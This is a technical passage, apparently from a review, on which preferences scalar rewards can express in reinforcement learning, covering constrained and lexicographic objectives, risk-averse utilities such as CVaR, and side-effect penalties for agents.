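Choosing the penalty also requires knowledge that a designer may not have. Skalse and Abate note that approximating a lexicographic objective with weights requires some prior knowledge of the highest achievable returns. The bound also depends on the smallest difference in safety, which can be tiny. If a choice is risky only when twenty fair coins all land heads, the difference is about one in a million. With the same range of earnings, the bound rises to about 58 million. With a penalty that large, an error of one in a million in the estimated risk of a crash would change a road's value by about 58, more than the 55 between the highest and lowest earnings.

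The argument also requires finitely many deterministic policies. Suppose a vehicle can drive at any speed $x$, earns a reward of $x$, and has a crash risk of $x^2/1{,}000{,}000$. With a crash penalty of $w$, its best speed is $500{,}000/w$, which is 50 at a penalty of 10,000 and 0.5 at a penalty of a million. The best speed is above zero for every finite penalty, but the lexicographic optimum is to stay parked.

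### Limits on expected returns

A constrained MDP states the designer's wishes differently. It has a main reward $R_0$, further rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and a threshold $\theta_i$ for each further reward. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \geq \theta_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

To limit accidents, for example, the designer can set $R_1$ to −1 for each accident and choose a threshold of −0.001. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

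Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show which axioms such a task violates. The agent chooses L or R twice, and the goal is to maximize the main reward while keeping the expected constrained reward at or above 0. Any lottery that meets this limit is better than any that doesn't.

| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
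| RR | 0 | 1 |

The constraint also violates independence. An even chance of RL or RR is better than a certain LL because it averages 0 on the constrained reward and meets the limit, while LL doesn't. When each is mixed equally with RR, both mixtures meet the limit, so the main reward decides between them. The mixture containing the even chance averages 0.25 on that reward and the one containing LL averages 0.5, so the order reverses, as it did for the autonomous taxi at the start.

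The published example of a continuity violation wrongly treats RR as breaking the limit, but the argument works with LR instead. Let $A$ be an even chance of RL or RR, $B$ an even chance of LR or RR, and $C$ a certain LR. $A$ and $B$ both meet the limit and $A$ has the higher main reward, while $C$ breaks the limit, so $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$. Continuity requires some mixture of $A$ and $C$ to be exactly as good as $B$. But $A$ only just meets the limit, so adding any chance of $C$ breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than $B$.

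A lexicographic MDP violates only continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* argues that optimal policies behave differently in constrained MDPs because these also violate independence. An example from Szepesvári illustrates the difference. The agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 on both rewards. In the left state it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained reward. The constrained reward must average at least 0.

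If the agent always starts on the left, it must always stay there. If it starts on the left half the time, it can always move. If it starts on the left three times out of four, the best policy is to move with probability one third. The agent then averages 0.5 on the main reward, twice as much as under the best deterministic policy that meets the limit. So the right behaviour in the left state depends on how often the agent would have started somewhere else. No stationary policy is best for every starting distribution, and the best one for a given distribution may have to randomise. Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained MDPs therefore violate even sequential consistency, the weaker principle that what to do next shouldn't depend on alternatives that never happened.

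Randomising can be hard to justify to users. Szepesvári observes that if a website chooses at random what each customer sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result. But when randomisation is allowed, linear programming can find the best constrained policy, whereas if the policy must be deterministic, even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a map of $N$ places into an environment and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its starting place. A deterministic policy has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ if and only if it visits all $N$ places once before returning to the start. Two constraints can force the return to equal that number, so a fast method for deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints would also decide whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

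To rank all policies and not only choose the best, Skalse and Abate use a version with two rewards. Policies that miss the threshold rank by the constrained reward and those that meet it rank by the main reward. Policies that meet the threshold always rank above those that miss it. No scalar Markov reward reproduces this ranking unless the two rewards rank policies identically or the threshold is irrelevant because every policy meets it or none does. A linear value has to increase in the same direction everywhere, but this ranking changes direction at the threshold. (They also list the case where the best policies only just reach the threshold as an exception. That is too generous, because the main reward still has to break ties among those policies.)

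### What a Lagrange multiplier can do

The standard way to turn a constraint into a reward is to add a weighted term for it to the main reward. For a single constraint, the merged reward is $R_0 + \lambda R_1$, where $R_0$ is the main reward, $R_1$ is the reward that the constraint applies to, and the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent give up more of the main reward to satisfy the constraint.

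In the two-step example, the merged reward is $1 - \lambda$ for LL and RL, $\lambda$ for RR and $-\lambda$ for LR. When $\lambda$ is below one half, the agent chooses LL or RL and breaks the limit. When it is above one half, the agent always chooses RR, which meets the limit but earns no main reward. At exactly one half, LL, RL and RR tie at 0.5, as do all mixtures of them, including the best constrained policy, which chooses RL and RR equally often. So the multiplier gives the right trade-off between the main reward and the limit, and the best achievable main reward, 0.5, but an agent that maximises the merged reward has no reason to choose the right mixture.

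A linear reward always has an optimum at a corner of the set of occupancy measures that policies can reach, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A constraint can cut off the best corner and leave the new optimum partway along an edge. Any linear reward that makes this point optimal must be constant along the whole edge, so the corners at both ends are optimal too.

Learning algorithms avoid this problem by continually adjusting the penalty, raising it when the current policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors, where a player has a reason to randomise only because the opponent could adapt. Similarly, the possibility that the penalty will change keeps the policy from becoming deterministic.

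The outcome depends on whether the policy or the constraint's multiplier updates faster. In Szepesvári's simulation, an agent with two actions had to take the lower-reward one at least half the time. When the multiplier changed faster, the policy slowly settled near one half, with oscillations. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between always and never taking the lower-reward action. He found that nearly all published methods with two update speeds updated the policy faster. Safe RLHF, a method for post-training language models, also adjusts a multiplier during training.

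This approach trains the agent with a scalar reward at every step, but the reward function changes during training, so no single reward function expresses the task. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows that a wider class of problems, including constrained MDPs, can't be expressed with reward functions that stay fixed over time.

### Should safety have absolute priority?

With a lexicographic objective, the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between lives and earnings. It also protects against mistakes in the less important reward. If someone accidentally enters the robot's earnings in cents instead of dollars, a robot maximizing a weighted sum may go onto the motorway, but a lexicographic ranking doesn't change. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* suggests using such objectives to rank keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment it shouldn't leave, above making it useful.

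The main argument against absolute priority is that almost everything carries some risk. The vehicle that can choose any speed stays parked, and a person who gave absolute priority to avoiding fatal accidents would never drive to work. Most people accept small risks for ordinary benefits, so their preferences are closer to a large finite penalty for accidents than to an infinite one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that the designer can't trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

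Usefulness also counts only when two policies are exactly equally safe. If the risks of different actions differ even in the tenth decimal place, the agent will choose the safest one and ignore usefulness. Errors in learned estimates have the same effect, because they make equally safe policies appear to differ in safety. Absolute priority makes more sense when many policies achieve the best possible result on the first objective. If an agent can reach its goal with certainty by a hundred different routes, "reach the goal, then save time" lets it choose the fastest of them.

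Designers can create more ties by ignoring small differences in risk, but this can make their preferences cyclic. Suppose three policies have crash risks of 0, 0.009 and 0.018 and earn 1, 2 and 3, and the designer treats risk differences below 0.01 as ties. The second policy then beats the first and the third beats the second, both on earnings, but the first beats the third on safety. Neither a scalar nor a vector of utilities can represent this cycle, because it violates transitivity. Measuring each policy's risk against that of the safest policy avoids the cycle. The first two policies are then acceptable, and the designer picks the second, which earns more. But this replaces absolute priority with a constrained MDP, in which the risk limit is 0.01 above the lowest achievable risk.

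## Attitudes to risk

In the taxi and robot examples, avoiding accidents was a separate objective from earnings. A designer may also want the agent to be cautious about the earnings themselves. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably achieves a return of 5 with one that achieves 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so an ordinary learner takes it, though many people would prefer the certain 5.

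### Caution as a concave function

Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a concave function $f$ to the return $G$ and ranking policies by the expected value of $f(G)$. Because $f$ is concave, each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. With $f(G) = \sqrt{G}$, the sure return of 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66.

This ranking still uses the expected value of one number per trajectory, so it satisfies the four classical axioms. A scalar reward with memory can express it by giving the change in $f$ at each step, but a Markov reward can't if the state doesn't record how much the agent has collected. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent already has 100 when it meets the same choice. The sure 5 now gives $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$, while the gamble gives the average of $\sqrt{100}$ and $\sqrt{111}$, about 10.27. The agent should now take the gamble, but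 the Markov reward is the same for an agent with 100 as for an agent with nothing.

### Agreement on certain outcomes

Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate implies that, when $\gamma \geq 0.5$, a designer cannot replace the original reward $R_1$ with another Markov reward $R_2$ whose return is an increasing, strictly concave function of the original return. The theorem shows that if the two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, so that one trajectory has a higher return than another under $R_1$ exactly when it does under $R_2$, then their returns satisfy $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$.

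The assumption does not cover gambles. A cautious person and a risk-neutral one both prefer \$11 to \$5, and disagree only when chance is involved. But if two Markov rewards rank all guaranteed trajectories the same way, they must also rank all gambles the same way.

The proof writes numbers in base $1/\gamma$. For example, let $\gamma = 0.5$ and suppose three state-action pairs earn 0, 0.75 and 1. Repeating the middle pair forever gives a return of 1.5, and so does taking the best pair twice and then the worst pair forever. The two trajectories must therefore also tie under the second reward. If that reward also gives the worst pair 0 and the best pair 1, it has to give the middle pair exactly 0.75. Raising it to 0.87, the square root of 0.75, would break the tie.

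When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, sequences of best and worst steps can produce every return between the lowest and the highest, much as strings of binary digits represent every number between 0 and 1. Every intermediate reward therefore appears in a tie of this kind, which fixes its value.

When $\gamma$ is below 0.5, there are gaps between the reachable returns. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its lower bound on $\gamma$, but it does need some bound. With $\gamma = 0.1$, step rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all trajectories in the same order as step rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, because the first step at which two trajectories earn different amounts outweighs everything after it. However, scaling and shifting cannot turn one set of rewards into the other. The bound matters little in practice, since designers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

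The theorem excludes all the standard risk-averse utilities, provided that the original reward distinguishes between at least some trajectories.

| Utility | $f(G)$, with $\alpha > 0$ | Aversion to a fixed gamble as past return grows (no discounting) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$ | Unchanged |
| Power | $(G^{1-\alpha} - 1)/(1-\alpha)$, with $\alpha \neq 1$ | Falls |
| Logarithmic | $\ln G$ | Falls |
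| Quadratic | $G - \alpha G^2$, for $G$ up to $1/(2\alpha)$ | Rises |

The result covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that never occur in a particular environment. In some environments, such as tree-shaped ones, a Markov reward can reproduce a concave function of the return.

Skalse and Abate explain the theorem by pointing out that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. That explanation fits three rows of the table, but exponential utility requires a different one.

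### Exponential utility

Since $e^{-\alpha(x+y)} = e^{-\alpha x}e^{-\alpha y}$, past earnings multiply the exponential term of every option by the same factor and drop out of the comparison. Without discounting, an agent can therefore use dynamic programming, with one number for each state and step. Let $V(s)$ be the certain return that is exactly as good as continuing optimally from $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) - \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\alpha V(s')} \right],$$

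where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, and $V(s')$ refers to the following step. The only change from ordinary planning is that an exponential average replaces the plain one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an even chance of 11 or 0 is as good as a certain 4.06, so the agent prefers the sure 5.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study environments with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and no extra information in the state. They prove that the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly in every such environment. Any rescaling that preserves the ranking counts as the same objective. The proof uses two properties of dynamic programming. First, it chooses an action in each state without regard to what might have happened in other states, so mixing two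 lotteries with the same third one must not reverse their order. Only expected utilities satisfy this condition. Second, it ignores the reward collected so far, so adding the same amount to every return must not reverse the order of two lotteries either. Among expected utilities, only linear and exponential ones meet this second condition.

An objective can be solvable by dynamic programming without being expressible as an additive Markov reward. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and two steps that each earn 5. One step has a utility of 0.39, but both together have a utility of 0.63, less than twice as much. A fixed discount on the second step could fix this case, but not every case. Earning 5 and then 11 gives the same total, and so the same utility, as earning 11 and then 5, but a fixed discount below 1 would favour earning the larger amount first.

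A variable discount does work. For a transition $t$ that earns $r(t)$, followed by a history $h$, the exponential utility satisfies

$$u(t \cdot h) = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}\right) + e^{-\alpha r(t)}\, u(h).$$

This has the form that Bowling and colleagues require in their Markov Reward Theorem, with $1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}$ as the reward and $e^{-\alpha r(t)}$ as the discount. If $r(t)$ is negative at some step, the discount at that step exceeds 1. The preference then still satisfies memorylessness but breaks their fifth axiom.

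Discounting the original rewards removes most of these advantages. When the agent plans from the start, rewards after $t$ steps are multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which reduces its aversion to gambles over them from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\gamma^t$. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent chooses between a sure 5 and the gamble at every step. Its best plan is to take the 5 for eleven steps and gamble from then on. An ordinary MDP always has a stationary optimal policy, so no Markov reward with a fixed discount can make this plan better than every stationary policy.

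The plan is also inconsistent over time. If the agent recalculated at the twelfth step with the same $\alpha$, it would take the 5 again. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming can still find the plan if the objective changes at each step. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, prefer a recursion from 1975 that imposes consistency between steps. But this recursion defines a different objective from the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, so it doesn't help an agent that needs the original one.

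### Variance penalties

Some measures of risk are not expected utilities. A common one is the mean return minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the return. When returns are normally distributed, it ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does with $\alpha = 2\lambda$, but the two rankings can differ for other distributions.

Bowling and colleagues describe a two-step example. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, here with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1.

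| Rule for the second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Take the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Taking the opposite cancels the randomness and always scores 1. Always taking 1 scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Cancelling is therefore better when

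$$1 > 1.5 - 0.25\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 2.$$

Cancelling requires memory. An agent that can't remember the first reward takes 1 with some fixed probability $p$, which gives a mean of $0.5 + p$ and a variance of $0.25 + p(1-p)$. Its score is never highest at an intermediate $p$, and the best it can do is always take 1. This scores lower than cancelling once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

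Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. If the state records the first reward, a Markov reward can give the agent more for choosing the opposite, which is enough to make the best policy optimal. But this doesn't reproduce the whole ranking. At $\lambda = 3$ the coin-tosser scores less than both "always take 1" and "always take 0", while any scalar reward, with or without memory, puts its value halfway between theirs.

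The variance penalty also breaks the independence axiom. At $\lambda = 3$, a certain return of 1 scores 1 and beats an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. Mixing each option equally with a certain return of 2 reverses the order, because the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second scores 1.19.

This example is weaker evidence against Markov rewards than it looks, because the preference is hard to defend. Always taking 1 never returns less than cancelling, and half the time it returns more. The variance penalty applies to good luck as well as bad, so an agent that has just received 1 turns down another 1 that it could take without giving anything up. That choice is not optimal under any increasing utility function. The agent that gambles only when it already has 100 is a better argument for memory.

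### The worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids that flaw because it depends only on bad outcomes. The CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average return in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. At $\tau = 0.5$, a guaranteed return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1.

CVaR also violates independence, as an example in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* shows. If we mix each of those two lotteries equally with a guaranteed return of 2, the worst half of the first mixture averages 0. The second mixture returns −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half averages 0.5. This reverses their order, so no scalar reward reproduces the CVaR ranking over all lotteries.

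Finding the best policy is easier than reproducing the ranking, thanks to the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_g \left( g - \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g - G,\, 0)\big] \right).$$

For a fixed target $g$, the expression in brackets is the expected value of a concave function of the return. This function penalises returns below the target but doesn't reward returns above it. At $\tau = 0.1$, the penalty is 10 per unit of shortfall. A planner can find the best policy for each target and then pick the best target. A grid of targets is enough, because setting the target too low by $\varepsilon$ lowers the achievable value by at most $\varepsilon$.

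With the best target, every policy that maximises the bracketed expression also maximises CVaR. A scalar reward with memory can therefore make only CVaR-optimal policies optimal, without the unwanted ties that arise in constrained MDPs. The same approach works for the variance penalty, where the target is the mean return. In the two-step example with $\lambda = 3$ and a target of 1, returns of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1, so the agent aims for exactly 1. However, the right target depends on what the environment makes achievable, so the designer must solve much of the problem before writing down the reward.

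Some problems call for the opposite attitude. In a search for new algorithms, a failed attempt does little harm and an exceptional one is very valuable, so it makes sense to maximise the average of the best outcomes. A similar choice of target works for this objective.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

An agent that cares about a function of its total return doesn't need to remember its whole history. It needs the total so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this number the stock $c$ and updates it after each reward $r$ by

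$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ converts past rewards into the units of the current step. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 90 collected now counts as 100 at the next step, because new rewards at that step are discounted by 10% relative to now.

With the stock in the state, a Markov reward can treat an agent with 100 differently from an agent with nothing. Without discounting, the reward $f(c') - f(c)$ is enough, where $c$ and $c'$ are the stock before and after the step. Under square-root utility, winning 11 earns a reward of 3.32 for an agent with nothing and 0.54 for an agent with 100. Like the history-based reward, this one depends on past rewards, but only through their total, so there is much less to remember. If each step earns a whole number from 0 to 10, there are about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ possible sequences of twenty rewards but only 201 possible totals. Even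 so, Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice than ordinary ones.

The designer can also choose the starting stock. Suppose each apple earns 1, there is no discounting, and the utility is $-|c|$, which is highest at zero. An agent that starts with a stock of −3 collects exactly three apples. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various scores, depending on its starting stock.

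To handle objectives beyond expected utility, the same paper combines the stock with distributional dynamic programming. For each state and stock, the planner stores the whole probability distribution of future returns instead of its mean. It adds the stock to each return and chooses the action whose distribution scores best. Two conditions on the scoring rule determine whether this works:

- *Indifference to mixtures.* If each of several lotteries is at least as good as its counterpart, then drawing one of them at random is at least as good as drawing one of the counterparts with the same probabilities.
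- *Indifference to $\gamma$.* If one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when every return is multiplied by $\gamma$.

For tasks with a bounded number of steps, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient. If either does not hold, there is an environment in which choosing the best-scoring action at each step fails. For endless discounted tasks, both are still necessary, and they are sufficient if the score is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. It is not known whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary.

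Some form of continuity seems to matter. Suppose the score is the probability that the total return is above zero, and the agent can either wait and earn nothing or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Waiting one more step never lowers the score as long as the agent collects later, so the planner can choose to wait at every step and never collect the reward.

Every expected utility satisfies the condition on mixtures, so the method can optimise any expected utility when there is no discounting and the number of steps is bounded. Discounting is more restrictive. The penalty for shortfalls below a target meets all three conditions if the designer builds the target into the starting stock. Exponential utility fails the condition on $\gamma$, because shrinking all the amounts makes the agent more willing to gamble. Earlier methods stored the current discount $\gamma^t$ alongside the reward so far,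 and Ávila Pires and his co-authors suspect that doing so would remove the condition on $\gamma$.

Even with the stock in the state, some objectives that dynamic programming can solve have no equivalent reward. The paper proves that only expected utilities that are indifferent to $\gamma$ can become an ordinary reward on the enlarged state. Its counterexample is an objective that scores a lottery 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. Distributional dynamic programming can optimise this score in undiscounted tasks with a bounded number of steps, but the score violates independence. A safe lottery scores higher than an unsafe one, but if each is mixed with the same unsafe lottery, both mixtures score 0. Under any scalar reward that made the safe lottery better, the mixture containing it would also be better, however much the agent remembered.

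## Tasks about what remains possible, and rewards that must work in many environments

The objectives discussed so far depend on what happens when the agent follows a policy, but some instructions concern what the agent could do instead. An agent told to "always be able to return to the start" obeys if it could return at every step, even if it never does. It disobeys as soon as it enters a place with no way out, whether or not it tries to leave.

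Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the distinction philosophers draw between what is the case and what is possible or necessary. They formalise them with a modal reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,P)$, which depends on the environment's transition probabilities $P$ as well as the state and action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which $P$ makes it impossible for the agent to get back to the start.

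Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. Substituting that environment's $P$ into the modal reward gives this ordinary reward, which depends only on the state and action. The theorem also states that no ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This part is true by definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous when some ordinary reward reproduces its rankings in every environment. An example is still needed to show that a task people care about isn't vacuous.

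### A door that locks

Suppose an agent starts in a hall next to a study. At each step it can stay where it is or try to go through the door. In one environment the door stays open, and in the other it locks the agent in once it enters the study. The designer wants the agent to work in the study, but only if it can get back to the hall. The modal reward is 1 for each step in the study if the hall is still reachable, −1 if it isn't, and 0 for each step in the hall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are as follows.

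| Policy | Door stays open | Door locks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the study and stay there | 9 | −9 |
| Try the door at every step | 4.74 | −9 |

If the door stays open, an ordinary reward of 1 for each step in the study works, and if it locks, a reward of −1 works. No single ordinary reward works in both environments, because an agent that stays in the hall produces the same trajectory in both, and so does an agent that enters the study and stays there. Any reward computed from states and actions therefore gives each of these policies the same return in both environments, but the task requires their order to reverse.

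This argument doesn't depend on the reward being Markov or scalar. A history-based reward also fails, because the agent in the study has the same history in both environments. A vector of rewards fails too, because each policy has the same vector in both. The reward lacks information about what the door would have done if the agent had tried it.

A designer can supply this information by recording in the state whether the door locks. The two environments then become parts of one larger environment, and an ordinary Markov reward can treat a locked study differently from an open one. Adding the previous action to the state in the XOR task is the same kind of repair, but here the designer must know in advance which facts about the environment will matter.

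Skalse and Abate want modal tasks mainly because engineers often train an agent in a simulator and then use it elsewhere. "Never enter a state from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one" is stricter than "never enter an unsafe state", so it leaves a margin if things go wrong more easily outside the simulator than in it.

### One reward for a list of environments

Abel and colleagues also ask when one reward can work in several environments, but they keep the task fixed, as a set or ordering of policies, while the environment changes. In the door example, the ordering itself changes. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that even when the task is fixed, each environment may have a reward that expresses it while no single reward does so in all of them.

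The proof uses two environments in which the agent begins in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, after a first step that makes no difference. The task is to take $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In the first environment, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ moves it to the other state, so an agent doing the task ends up in $s_1$ and stays there. In the second, the effects are swapped, so the agent ends up in $s_2$ and stays there. A reward that depends only on the state must therefore be higher for $s_1$ in the first environment and higher for $s_2$ in the second.

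This proof stops working once the reward can also depend on the action, because a reward of 1 for each correct action then expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for such rewards, and a small change to the two-state environment of the earlier sections shows that they do. Put a corridor between $s_0$ and $s_1$ that takes one step to cross in one environment and two in the other. The task ranks $\pi_{11}$ first, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ equal, and $\pi_{22}$ last, and all four policies behave identically in the corridor. The tie requires

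$$x_1 - x_2 = \gamma^2 (y_1 - y_2) \quad \text{with the short corridor,} \qquad x_1 - x_2 = \gamma^3 (y_1 - y_2) \quad \text{with the long one.}$$

Each equation is easy to satisfy alone. Together they force both differences to be zero, and then all four policies tie.

When a common reward exists, a designer can find it in polynomial time, as with a single environment. Proposition 4.6 extends the single-environment linear program by putting the inequalities from every environment on the list into one program, which either finds a common reward or shows that there is none. The list must be finite, and the designer must know the transition probabilities of every environment on it. If a common reward exists, the designer doesn't need to know which of these environments the agent will inhabit, so Abel and colleagues go too far for this case when they conclude from Theorem 4.7 that the designer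 must know precisely which one it is.

### From "able to return" to side effects

Research on side effects has produced the most developed modal rewards. It aims to stop an agent from damaging things that its reward doesn't mention, without making the designer list them all. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the simplest approach, penalising the agent for making the starting state unreachable, is too crude.

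In one of their grid environments, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box somewhere it can be moved back from. Even then, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the short one.

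Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much the agent has lost. Let $\text{reach}(x,y)$ be the highest probability of ever getting from state $x$ to state $y$. (A discounted version also counts how long it takes.) They compare the current state $s$ with a baseline state $b$, which represents what would have happened otherwise. The relative reachability penalty is

$$d(s; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(\text{reach}(b,x) - \text{reach}(s,x),\, 0\big),$$

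the average loss of reachability over all states. The agent's reward is its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, because some tasks need irreversible actions. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs.

In the door example, suppose the baseline is the hall and the task reward is 1 per step in the study. If the door stays open, entering the study makes nothing unreachable, so the penalty is 0. If it locks, the agent can no longer reach one of the two states, so $d = 0.5$. The same formula therefore gives different penalties in the two environments.

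The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, it may undo its own work. In another test, agents with some versions of the penalty earned a reward for taking a vase off the belt, then put it back to break. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once, when it enters the locked study. Working there is worth 9 in total, so $\beta$ must exceed 18 to keep the agent out.

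In the box environment, Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 0 meant pushing the box into the corner and 1 meant taking the safe route. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with no penalty scored 0, as did agents penalised for making the baseline state unreachable. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. But calculating this penalty exactly is impractical beyond small grids, because the calculation covers every pair of states and uses a simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

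Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on an auxiliary reward $R_i$ after taking action $a$. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step in the hall. Entering the study then changes what the agent could earn on it by 0.9 if the door stays open and by 9 if it locks. Any $\lambda$ between 1 and 10 makes the agent enter only when the door stays open.

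The auxiliary rewards needn't describe anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states where patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for some cells, and the researchers measured side effects as damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary reward, taken from a neural network that had learned to compress images of the game, and the agent learned the $Q$ values from experience. On the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39% of the side effects.

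The results on other tasks were weaker. On one, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. On another, the agent caused 63% as many side effects as it did without the penalty, but it also earned less reward. Most experiments tested agents on their training levels. When every episode used a new level of one easier task, even the worst setting tested caused fewer side effects than training without the penalty. Agents stopped moving altogether when the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, was too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that adjusts as the agent runs.

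Skalse and Abate sketch a more general method, in which the agent learns ordinary values for several "could I do this?" tasks and its reward depends on them. For the ability to return, they suggest multiplying the task reward by a number that falls to 0 when the agent can no longer get back to the start. This works only if the task reward is never negative. If each step gives a reward of -1, multiplying by 0 removes the penalty, so the agent has a reason to lock itself in. Any agent that learns from experience may also have to go through a door to discover that it locks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can still make serious mistakes during training.

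### If the designer knows the environment

By Theorem 3, a designer who knows the environment can work out the right ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return, and that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. But if the designer has a simulator with a manageable number of states, a standard graph search can produce the list automatically, which weakens the first objection. The program that runs the search and assigns the rewards takes the environment as an input, so it is a modal reward. For a known training environment, the theorem therefore rules out only a fixed table of rewards that the designer writes without looking at the environment.

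Developers of software agents already write graders of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a simulated office in which each tool's effects are marked as reversible or irreversible. A checker that needs no human labels replays an agent's actions and fails the agent if it deleted something or sent an email without the user's confirmation.

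A grader that can inspect the environment may still miss unrequested changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct solutions to tasks from two benchmarks so that they also made an unrequested change. AppWorld's grader passed duplicate actions, such as a second request for the same payment, in six tasks. WorkArena's grader, called once after submission, passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field. Researchers use such verdicts as rewards, so training wouldn't discourage these mistakes. In AppWorld, adding one check for each type of task was enough to reject all six duplicates while still passing the correct runs. These graders had access to the information they needed, so their errors aren't evidence of a limit on what rewards can express.

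The objection is much weaker when the agent will act somewhere other than where it trained. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to train web agents only on sandboxed copies of sites, because an exploring agent might otherwise press a real delete button thousands of times. This sensible precaution recreates the door example. The same click is harmless in the sandbox but permanent on the live site, and a reward that depends only on the click is the same in both.

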